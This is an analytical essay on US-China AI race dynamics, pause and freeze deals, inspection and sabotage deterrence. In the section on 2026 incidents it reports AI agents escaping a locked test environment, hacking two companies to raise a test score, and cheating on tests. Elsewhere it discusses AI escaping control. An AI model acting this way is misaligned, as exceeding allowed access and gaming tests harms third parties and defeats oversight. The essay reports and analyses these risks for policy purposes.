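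Official and Party publications have also begun to discuss a sudden acceleration. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing's AI safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take this as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the article does not call for slower development. The article also gives no date for an intelligence explosion.

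Chinese leaders who fear falling behind could resist a freeze that left China in second place, even if they thought decisive AI was decades away. In July 2026 Xi warned of a "new historical injustice" in AI. Analysts cited in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) linked the phrase to a long-standing Chinese account of what the country lost by missing earlier technological revolutions.

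On this evidence, influential Americans probably still expect decisive AI sooner than Chinese leaders do. With that combination, both governments refuse a freeze when the risk of disaster is low. But the gap in expectations appears to be shrinking. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the AI Futures Project's new forecast and METR's main figures two days after the forecast came out. Chinese officials could not check most of the evidence behind the forecast and figures, because Anthropic had redacted it to avoid helping other developers.

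If Beijing also came to expect decisive AI within a year and doubted that it could catch up in time, it would want the freeze it now has reason to refuse. Washington would still refuse a freeze unless it put the risk of disaster above one in eight.

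## Fear of losing control of AI

In the last example, Washington accepted a freeze only if it put the risk of disaster above one in eight. The risk of losing control of AI can lead a government to accept a freeze because the disaster would harm both countries, whichever one built the AI. Winning the race would benefit one country at the other's expense, but it would not protect the winner from losing control of its own AI. Nor would slowing down alone protect a country from its rival's mistakes. Two governments with opposed aims may therefore still want the same agreement.

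Other things being equal, the side that fears a disaster more wants a deal more. Suppose both sides expect a race share of 0.5, but one puts the disaster risk at 0.3 and the other at 0.05. Racing is worth 0.35 to the first and 0.475 to the second, so a parity deal gives them gains of 0.15 and 0.025. The more fearful side would accept any share above 0.35, which means its rival could hold out for almost 0.65. A government that shows its fear may therefore get worse terms, so it has a reason to hide how worried it is.

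A disaster's severity matters as well as its likelihood. The yardstick gives a disaster a value of zero, the same as losing the whole benefit to the rival, but many people would consider it far worse. If a disaster instead has a value of −*C*, racing is worth (1 − *d*) × *q* − *d* × *C*. For a leading side with a race share (*q*) of 0.6 and a disaster risk (*d*) of 0.1, raising *C* from 0 to 1 cuts the value of racing from 0.54 to 0.44, which is low enough for that side to accept a parity deal it would otherwise refuse.

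### When each side would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, models the race around the harm a disaster would do. Two states each choose once, either to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make it as safe as possible. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster is worth −*C* to both.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
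|---|---|---|
| Δ | The gap: how much more capable the leading side is | 0, 0.1 or 0.2 |
| *W* | The winner's advantage | 1 (the winner takes all) |
| *C* | The cost of uncontrolled AI, compared with a safe win | Varies |
| σ | Uncertainty: how much the result depends on things other than the gap | 0.1 |
| *s* | The safety level: the chance that the winner's AI is safe | 0.85 for a state that races, 1 for one that pauses |

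The 15 percent risk from racing comes from surveys of experts. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51.4 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of human control. This makes 15 percent a reasonable figure to try, but nobody has measured the risk.

If both states race or both pause, the leading side wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50 percent at parity and 88 percent at a capability gap of 0.2. If only one state races, it moves faster, which has the same effect as adding 1 − *s*, or 0.15, to its capability. At a gap of 0.2, racing alone raises the trailing side's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, but the leading side's only from 88 to 97 percent.

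A state whose rival is pausing has to weigh those extra chances against the danger. Let *p* be its chance of winning if it pauses too, and *r* its chance if it races. Racing gains it *W* × (*r* − *p*), the value of the extra victories. Racing also costs it *r* × (1 − *s*) × (1 + *C*), because each victory now has a 15 percent chance of turning a gain of 1 into a loss of *C*. The state does better by pausing when the cost is at least as large as the gain, which happens when

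*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1.

Here *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ, and *L* is the state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. A state that expects to lose has more to gain from extra speed, so it must fear a disaster more before it will hold back.

If the rival is racing, a state that pauses falls further behind. It does so willingly only when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1.

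With the values in the table above, *B* is 1.5 and the thresholds for *C* are as follows.

| Gap | Leading side pauses if its rival pauses | Trailing side pauses if its rival pauses | Leading side pauses even if its rival races | Trailing side pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (parity) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Any cost | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

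At parity, each state will match the other's pause only if it considers a disaster at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At a gap of 0.2, the leading side will match a pause regardless of how bad it considers a disaster, because a nine-point higher chance of winning is not worth a 15 percent risk. The trailing side will match a pause only if it considers a disaster at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the ratio is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leading side pauses and the trailing side races.

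#### Four possible results

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds". In Preemption, both sides race. In Trust, either a mutual pause or a mutual race is stable, as in the stag hunt. In Subversion, the leading side pauses while the trailing side races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both sides pause. The next table shows the values of *C* that produce each world in the example.

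| Gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (parity) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

With these values, Preemption extends furthest at a gap of about 0.13, where both states race at any cost below 3.1, although the paper describes it as dominant when the two sides are nearly level. At that gap, the trailing side is far enough behind to be tempted by a gamble, but still close enough for the leading side to fear it.

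A larger gap also makes a mutual pause harder to reach, because the trailing side becomes harder to persuade. For both sides to pause, the harm from a disaster has to be at least 1.6 at parity, 2.8 at a gap of 0.1 and 3.6 at a gap of 0.2. But a larger gap removes the need for trust. At a gap of 0.2, a leading side that puts the harm above 1.4 pauses whatever its rival does, so a trailing side that fears disaster enough can safely pause too.

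#### Why the leading side is readier here

The thresholds show when a state would keep to a pause without being forced to. Whether it wants an agreement depends instead on what would happen without one. The table gives the value of each result at a gap of 0.2 and a cost of disaster of 2.

| Result | Leading side | Trailing side | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
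| Only the trailing side races | 0.51 | 0.21 | 6% |
| Only the leading side races | 0.53 | −0.26 | 15% |
| Both race | 0.45 | −0.20 | 15% |

Without an agreement, the leading side pauses and the trailing side races. An enforced mutual pause would raise the leading side's result from 0.51 to 0.88 and lower the trailing side's from 0.21 to 0.12, so only the leading side wants one. It could compensate the trailing side for its loss of 0.09 and still benefit, since its own gain would be 0.37.

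If both sides would otherwise race, both want the agreement, because the leading side gains 0.43 and the trailing side 0.32. The trailing side has less reason to sign if it expects its rival to slow down anyway, so a leading side that is visibly afraid of its own technology loses some bargaining power.

In this model, the leading side is more willing to accept a mutual pause because the pause, like a guardrail deal, removes the danger without changing its 88 percent chance of winning. A parity deal that gave each side an even chance of a safe win would be worth 0.5 to both. The leading side would refuse it because it gets 0.51 without a deal, while the trailing side would eagerly accept 0.5 in place of 0.21. This is why the trailing side is more willing to accept the equal treaty that Aarne and Petrie studied. The leading side would also refuse a pause if it expected its rival to use the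 time to catch up, reducing its own chance of winning from 88 percent to about half.

The last column shows that the leading side's restraint matters more for safety. The chance of disaster falls from 15 to 6 percent if only the leading side pauses, but stays almost the same if only the trailing side does, because the leading side will probably build superintelligence first and will have hurried. Beijing could reasonably conclude that it has little to gain by slowing down before Washington does.

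#### What the model leaves out

The states in this model move only once, so neither can punish cheating or respond to a near-disaster. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game, a state would pause only until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead. The states also can't continue development more carefully, though that may be more realistic than stopping. Roussel and colleagues describe σ partly as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two sides' chances of winning always add up to 1, so somebody always builds it in the model.

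The most important assumption here is that both sides consider disaster equally harmful. Suppose instead that, at a gap of 0.2, Washington puts the harm at 2 and Beijing puts it at 4. Washington pauses whatever Beijing does, and Beijing also pauses because 4 is above its threshold of 3.6. If Washington puts the harm at 4 and Beijing puts it at 2, Washington pauses and Beijing races. Greater fear makes the leading country want an agreement more, but whether both pause voluntarily depends on fear in the trailing country.

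### Risk-taking by the side behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models the trailing side's temptation over many rounds. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and in each round either can deploy it or wait to understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely both to win the contest and to cause a disaster. A state's utility is 0 if it wins, −*e* if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between the two states and is always less than 1.

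A simplified case shows why a state that is behind might gamble by deploying AI now. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 percent chance of losing anyway. If winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −*e*, then deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.6*e* and waiting is worth −*e*, so the state gambles when *e* is above 0.25. If it were further behind, with only a 5 percent chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, *e* would have to be above two-thirds.

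The trailing side is therefore most dangerous when it is hostile and close enough to win by cutting corners. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare it to a runner who can win only by leaving the track. Runners far behind give up, and runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating. When a hostile side that was close behind catches up, the danger can fall, because it can then reach the same capability with a safer system. If the trailing side is weaker or less hostile, catching up raises the danger instead.

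If the leading side expects its rival to gamble on deploying early, it may deploy early too, to end the race before the rival causes a disaster. It has this motive only because the disaster would harm both sides. The leading side would value an agreement that stopped the gamble, even if it were confident of winning.

The draft also warns that guardrail deals can increase the overall danger by making a technology safer, because states may then deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone. In one example, with *e* at 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they can build if each attempt carries a disaster risk below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, it becomes stable for both to wait, at least until the trailing side catches up. A safety exchange that cut the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely. Reducing enmity, by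 contrast, either lowers the danger in the model or leaves it unchanged.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but added to their risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not measurably change their choices. They chose unsafe development more often when they were behind and when their opponent had just chosen it.

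The effect of an opponent's choice was fairly clear, but the evidence that falling behind encourages risk-taking was weak. The effect of being behind was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers had not planned to test it. Because the setback fell only on the player who took the risk, the experiment also does not test whether a danger to both players would restrain them.

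### How much winning is worth

Advocates of racing put the winner's advantage near 1. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival would be at stake. If he is right, a government will hold back only if it intensely fears disaster. Critics dispute either the size of the advantage or the danger of pursuing it. The table shows how changing either assumption affects the thresholds at which a state will match its rival's pause.

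| Assumptions | Either side, at parity | Trailing side, at a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, 15 percent risk from racing | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| *W* lowered to 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Risk from racing raised to 30 percent | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| σ raised to 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how much a country would gain by winning the AI race. They doubt that a small lead would be decisive, and they point out that the losing side would respond. AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so a rival could catch up by stealing them. A rival that expected to lose might also sabotage or even attack the leader's data centres. They admit that none of this is conclusive, since AI might make its owners much better at defending themselves.

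In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept that superintelligence might bring military dominance, but argue that it would have to improve extremely fast to do so, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and old methods may stop working. AI that could defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its own country if it escaped. On this argument, anyone who puts *W* at 1 should also raise their estimates of how likely a disaster is and how much harm it would do.

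The argument is awkward for advocates, but Katzke and Futerman take no view on how large the risk is. A president who expects a sudden leap in capability and trusts the engineers could accept their reasoning and still decide to race.

Advocates also reply that slower AI development might slow progress on safety, because researchers may need the most advanced systems to learn how to control them, and those systems could do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use to a country that cannot risk stopping when a model fails them.

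Fear of disaster can even encourage racing if a government distrusts its rival's engineers. In Katzke and Futerman's example from earlier, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If China were certain to gain dominance by building it, the United States would hold back once it considered loss of control more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance. But suppose China were equally likely to lose control. Holding back would then carry the same 10 percent chance of disaster as building, plus a 10 percent chance of Chinese dominance. The United States would build superintelligence however much it feared disaster, unless an agreement restrained China as well.

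*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which criticises Aschenbrenner's case, adds that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A US-China agreement would not remove the danger from programmes in other countries, although few of those have anything like American or Chinese computing power.

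The two governments may also disagree about *W*. If Beijing sees AI mainly as a source of economic growth, it may think coming second would be only a disappointment. With *W* at 0.7, its threshold for matching an American pause at a gap of 0.2 would be 2.2 instead of 3.6. Xi's warning of a "new historical injustice" suggests he thinks coming second would be worse than that.

### Loss of control, misuse and political disorder

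A government that calls AI dangerous may fear something other than loss of control. It may fear misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, for example to attack a power grid or design a weapon. It may also fear political disorder, in which AI weakens the government's hold on its own country through false stories, mass unemployment or a new centre of power. These fears lead to different kinds of agreement.

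Both governments have reason to limit misuse by criminals and terrorists, who could take a model built in one country and use it against the other. Shared tests and rules for open-weight models would help. But each government may fear misuse by the other government most. That fear is part of why each wants to win the AI race, and it makes them more reluctant to stop.

A government can manage much political disorder at home without a foreign agreement, by licensing AI services or controlling what they publish. A harder threat to manage is that whoever controlled a superintelligence could, as Katzke and Futerman argue, overpower their own country's institutions. Their concern is American democracy, but China's ruling party would have as much to fear from a company or faction with that power. A moratorium would address this fear, unlike an incident hotline.

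Solving the technical problem of controlling AI would leave several dangers in place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks, and only one involves a single AI system seizing power because its goals conflict with human ones. The others are misuse by whoever controls the AI, a war to stop a rival from getting it, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines. A government that worried mainly about war would want an agreement with its rival even if it completely trusted its own engineers to keep AI under control.

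### Concern in the United States

American officials have treated falling behind China as a bigger risk than losing control of AI. At the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026, Bessent said that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", placing it above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away from the United States, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026). In the model's terms, he puts *W* close to 1.

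A week later Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China at talks that weekend (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). According to ChinaTechNews, he said in November that the need to manage new kinds of risk would grow as AI advanced. A government with a high *W* and a modest fear of disaster would refuse limits and still welcome a guardrail deal, which is roughly what Washington has done.

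#### The incidents of 2026

The events that alarmed Americans in 2026 were of different kinds. In April, Claude Mythos found weaknesses in widely used software, which mainly raised fears of misuse because criminals could exploit them. The incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July was closer to loss of control. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Nobody had told the agents to do this; they were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

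The harm was far smaller than anything *C* is meant to represent. The incident is better evidence about the likelihood of losing control, since it showed that a leading developer could fail to contain its own agents. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. A pause delays a company's work and costs it money, so it is stronger evidence of concern than a speech.

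The agents were American, so Washington could respond to the incident by regulating American developers, and the incident alone is not a reason to seek a deal with China. In the earlier example, the leading side removes more than half of the danger by slowing down alone. Washington would need China's agreement to remove the rest, and to be sure that slowing down does not let China take the lead.

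*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued on 3 September, called the reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a warning shot and said that rogue models could endanger much of the country's digital infrastructure. State legislators can regulate companies, but they cannot sign a treaty with China.

#### Appeals to pace the frontier

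Axios reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code and that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies warned in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that once AI automates AI research, its capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement had 1,134 signatories when Stan (2026) reported on it, and 1,324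 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

The statement calls for the ability to slow down, but doesn't take a position on whether anyone should use it yet. It also says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This is the problem described in Trust and Preemption, as seen by people inside the race. They know more than most officials about what unreleased models can do, which gives their fear some weight. Their companies could also benefit from a slowdown that applied to every competitor, although OpenAI and Anthropic would give up a good deal of growth.

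These people fear losing control of AI, but they also care who wins. Willison noted that in the same weeks, Amodei repeated his warning that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than the United States and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Someone with both fears would want a freeze or a mutual pause that protected the American lead, and would resist parity. Axios found the same combination more widely among American developers and policymakers, who increasingly talked about a slowdown but feared that slowing down unilaterally would let China take the lead.

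Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development. Bessent's remarks in September suggest that the argument had not changed his priorities.

#### American opinion polls

The American public is more cautious about AI than its government. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In 2023, 61 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity, and 43 percent told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction.

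Roussel and colleagues use these figures to argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. The figures come from polls with different questions, so they show widespread concern but no trend. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. Most of the government action the paper cites as evidence, including President Biden's order on AI safety and the first international safety summits, dates from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration made winning the race its stated aim.

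Polls affect what a president can sign more than what he wants. A president who accepted limits on superintelligence would probably have public support. The same voters might object if the limits appeared to help China, a possibility these polls did not cover.

### Concern in China

Chinese official texts, such as Beijing's AI safety framework and the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion, discuss loss of control more directly than Bessent does. Tang Jie's warning about human oversight suggests that some of the concern also comes from the industry.

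These texts are hard to interpret. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a call for AI *anquan* may refer to runaway AI, foreign cyberattacks or forbidden political content. A framework that lists many risks also gives little evidence of which ones Party leaders would make sacrifices to avoid. In its May statement about "two leading AI powers", as Seth quoted it, the Foreign Ministry named no danger.

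Beijing also has a reason to talk about shared danger whether or not it is worried. A trailing side that wanted its rival to slow down would emphasise the risk of losing control, and a leading side that wanted to avoid restrictions would play it down. Fearon's point that statements are weak evidence when they are easy to make insincerely applies to both.

On paper, Beijing appears to worry more about losing control of AI, and Washington more about losing the race. If this reflects what their leaders believe, the prospects for a mutual pause are better than the example with equal fears suggests, because the trailing side's fear is the one that has to be high. But China's largest companies are still working towards self-improving AI. An order from Beijing to stop one of those projects on safety grounds would be much better evidence of fear than anything in *Qiushi*, and an American order to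 stop a training run would be equally strong evidence of fear in Washington.

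## Inspection, cheating and the threat of sabotage

If Beijing ordered a company to stop a training run, Washington would need a way to verify that the run had stopped. A side may therefore refuse an agreement that it would gain from if both sides kept it. Suppose a deal gives the United States a share of 0.6 and China 0.4, racing is worth 0.54 and 0.36 as before, and a side whose rival cheats successfully ends up with only 0.1. The United States then signs only if it thinks the chance of being cheated is below 12 percent, and China only if it thinks the chance is below about 13 percent.

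Inspection can bring that chance down, but inspectors see more than cheating.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

People usually explain arms races by saying that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this explanation is incomplete. Arming is not inherently hard to observe, so a state could remove the fear by letting foreigners inspect it. They argue that states often refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race.

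In their model, one state might arm and the other watches it. Each attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If an attempt fails, the watching state still detects it with probability τ. Succeeding is worth *G* more to the arming state than being caught and punished. *R* is the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for not arming, and δ is the weight that states give to the next round compared with this one. A deal without inspectors can hold when

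δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *R* ≥ δ × λ × *G* − *k*.

The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance that cheating ends it. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating minus the cost of cheating.

Suppose the two states have 10 to divide, and an arms race would waste 1, leaving the watching state with 6 and the other with 3. The 1 that a deal would save is the reward *R*. With λ = 0.2, *G* = 4, *k* = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the deal holds only if the watching state detects at least 61 percent of failed attempts. If its spies and satellites detect only 40 percent, it needs inspectors.

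But suppose the inspectors also learn so much about the other state's defences that the watching state's payoff from an arms race rises from 6 to 7.2. The watching state would then keep the deal only if it received at least 7.2. That would leave at most 2.8 for the inspected state, which can get 3 by keeping inspectors out. The two states therefore cannot make a deal, even though both would prefer one to a wasteful arms race.

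Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three cases that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq had nothing to hide but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which each country could count through espionage. During the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

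### Which side has more to lose from inspection

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training itself. From this information, they could work out how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

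For the United States, the main danger is that its methods would leak. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post by a METR employee, warns that full openness would wipe out much of the AI companies' intellectual property and a large part of the country's lead over China. The post predicts that governments will settle for more limited transparency, based on outside auditors. Daley adds that a side that expects to keep its lead would have no incentive to accept even monitoring that only warns of new models, whereas the side behind may welcome it.

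China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so each large site matters more to it. Weisiger similarly argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that monitoring is harder to combine with security when a country's nuclear forces are small. If China had five large clusters and the United States had 30, both invented figures, a country that lost three in an attack would lose 60 percent of its clusters if it were China and 10 percent if it were the United States. Inspectors might also find smuggled chips, which would help Washington tighten its export controls.

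These leaks do most of their damage if the agreement later collapses and the race resumes. The table is based on the 0.6 and 0.4 terms again, a disaster risk of 0.1, and the assumption that a serious leak moves 0.1 of the race share from one side to the other.

| What inspection reveals | US race share after a collapse | US refuses if the chance of collapse is above | China refuses if the chance of collapse is above |
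|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0.6 | Never refuses | Never refuses |
| American methods | 0.5 | 40% | Never refuses |
| Chinese weak points | 0.7 | Never refuses | 31% |

If both kinds of secret leaked and the effects cancelled out, neither side would have this reason to refuse. That favours reciprocal inspection, but negotiators could hardly know in advance that the effects would cancel out.

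On present evidence, the leading side probably has more to lose from close inspection, which could reveal how its laboratories train their models. Satellites can already find large data centres and their power supplies, but they can't see training methods. An agreement that only counted chips, by contrast, would reveal few American methods while showing Washington exactly how short of chips China was.

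### How the gap sets the inspection needed

The size of the lead determines how quickly inspectors have to find cheating. Suppose both countries agree to a freeze but China secretly continues, and the United States finds out after three months and immediately starts again.

| US lead at the start of the freeze | Position after three months, if China moves at the normal pace | Position after three months, if China moves at twice the normal pace |
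|---|---|---|
| 8 months | US 5 months ahead | US 2 months ahead |
| 4 months | US 1 month ahead | China 2 months ahead |
| 1 month | China 2 months ahead | China 5 months ahead |

With an eight-month lead, the United States can afford fairly slow inspection. With a one-month lead, the same three-month delay could decide the race.

China has no lead to protect it if the United States cheats. Three months of American cheating would widen an eight-month gap to 11 months. The risk to China depends on how close the freeze leaves the Americans to decisive AI. If they stopped six months of work short of it, China would have six months to discover any cheating and respond, or only two months if they stopped two months short. In either case, the United States would have eight months before Chinese cheating used up its lead.

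The trailing side needs faster inspection, inside the laboratories with the most valuable secrets. A long American lead worsens this conflict between inspection and secrecy, because only Beijing would then need close inspection. If the two countries are nearly level, both governments need to find cheating quickly, and each can expect to reveal about as much as it learns.

Daley points out that if a regime finds a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. He wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that start with extra inspections or the loss of market access. Hidden models create the same problem of late discovery for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh.

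### How far verification has come

An inspection regime has to establish that a country is using its declared computing power as agreed and that it has no large undeclared stock of chips. Researchers, including Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), now treat both as practical design problems.

The difficulty of inspection depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) consider how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how closely the two are mixed. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look like civilian ones. AI is hard to inspect on both counts. A large data centre is easy to find, but the same machines may serve paying customers and a military programme at different times of the same day.

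Aarne and Petrie propose building the checks into the chips, but each country would suspect the other of designing in a secret way around them. Such suspicion has some precedent, since people have speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the security parts together and justify every choice to each other. If they could not manage that, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors gave different results.

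Under the proposal, inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in every thousand would give them a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored devices. The same formula gives a less than 10 percent chance of catching a batch of 100. Sampling is a reasonable defence against secretly training a frontier model, which would take a large number of doctored chips. It is much weaker against theft, since a spy might need only one compromised device to extract a finished model.

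Other methods would let a data centre's operator prove that it had followed the rules without revealing how it trained its models. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of such information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would withstand a determined government. An inspector's future AI might extract secrets from records that look harmless today. Better algorithms can also make a limit on computing power obsolete by allowing a permitted training run to produce a forbidden capability.

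Better instruments won't settle how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Daley, drawing on the work of Nancy Gallagher, treats both numbers as political judgments about acceptable doubt. He expects similar arguments over AI, with a vicious circle in which fear of spying makes the inspected side restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand still more access.

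### Threatening a rival's data centres

A government that cannot get inspectors into its rival's laboratories might threaten to sabotage them. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system modelled on nuclear deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that sought dominance through superintelligence would expect its rivals to stop it, by covert sabotage if possible and otherwise by open cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and that the US and China are already in roughly this position. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the idea from racing, because mutual threats would slow both sides down.

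A credible threat of sabotage makes racing less valuable to the side that is ahead. Without that threat, racing is worth 0.54 to the United States, as before, and the United States refuses parity. If it believes there is a 30 percent chance that China would sabotage its project and shift 0.3 of the total benefit to itself, the expected US share from racing falls from 0.6 to 0.51. Racing is then worth only 0.46, so the United States accepts parity. A 15 percent chance of successful sabotage would be about enough to change its choice.

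The same threat leads China to demand more from a deal. Its expected race share rises from 0.4 to 0.49, which makes racing worth 0.44 to China, so it would now refuse the 0.6 and 0.4 terms it used to accept. But sabotage could also start a war. If the risk of war doubled the disaster risk to 0.2, racing would be worth about 0.41 to the United States and 0.39 to China, and both would accept either deal. Deterrence therefore gives both sides a reason to agree partly by raising the risk of disaster.

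Critics doubt that the threat would stay credible and controlled. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attack alone, which they regard as dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that a country's buildings would still be exposed after it had secured its networks, but that is the situation their critics fear. *To MAIM or not to MAIM*, a forum post, calls the scheme unrealistic and warns that an AI race increases the temptation to strike a competitor first. It proposes making systems harder to attack instead. That would reduce the temptation, but it would also remove the milder forms of sabotage that MAIM depends on.

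A threat of sabotage also needs a recognisable trigger. A government watching from outside may not know whether its rival is training an ordinary model or making a bid for dominance, so it could attack by mistake or wait too long. Sabotage is therefore a poor substitute for inspection, because both require much the same information to work well.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, combines inspection with a threat of destruction that both sides agree to in advance. The project offers Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

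#### Why each side signs

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that it assumes the United States will make wise choices but has every other country follow its own interests. By the late 2020s, several shocks like the one over Claude Mythos have convinced Washington that it is losing control of AI, but its analysts warn that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage. The president therefore proposes joint regulation. Beijing has similar fears and also believes it is losing the race, so it sees an enforced tie as an improvement.

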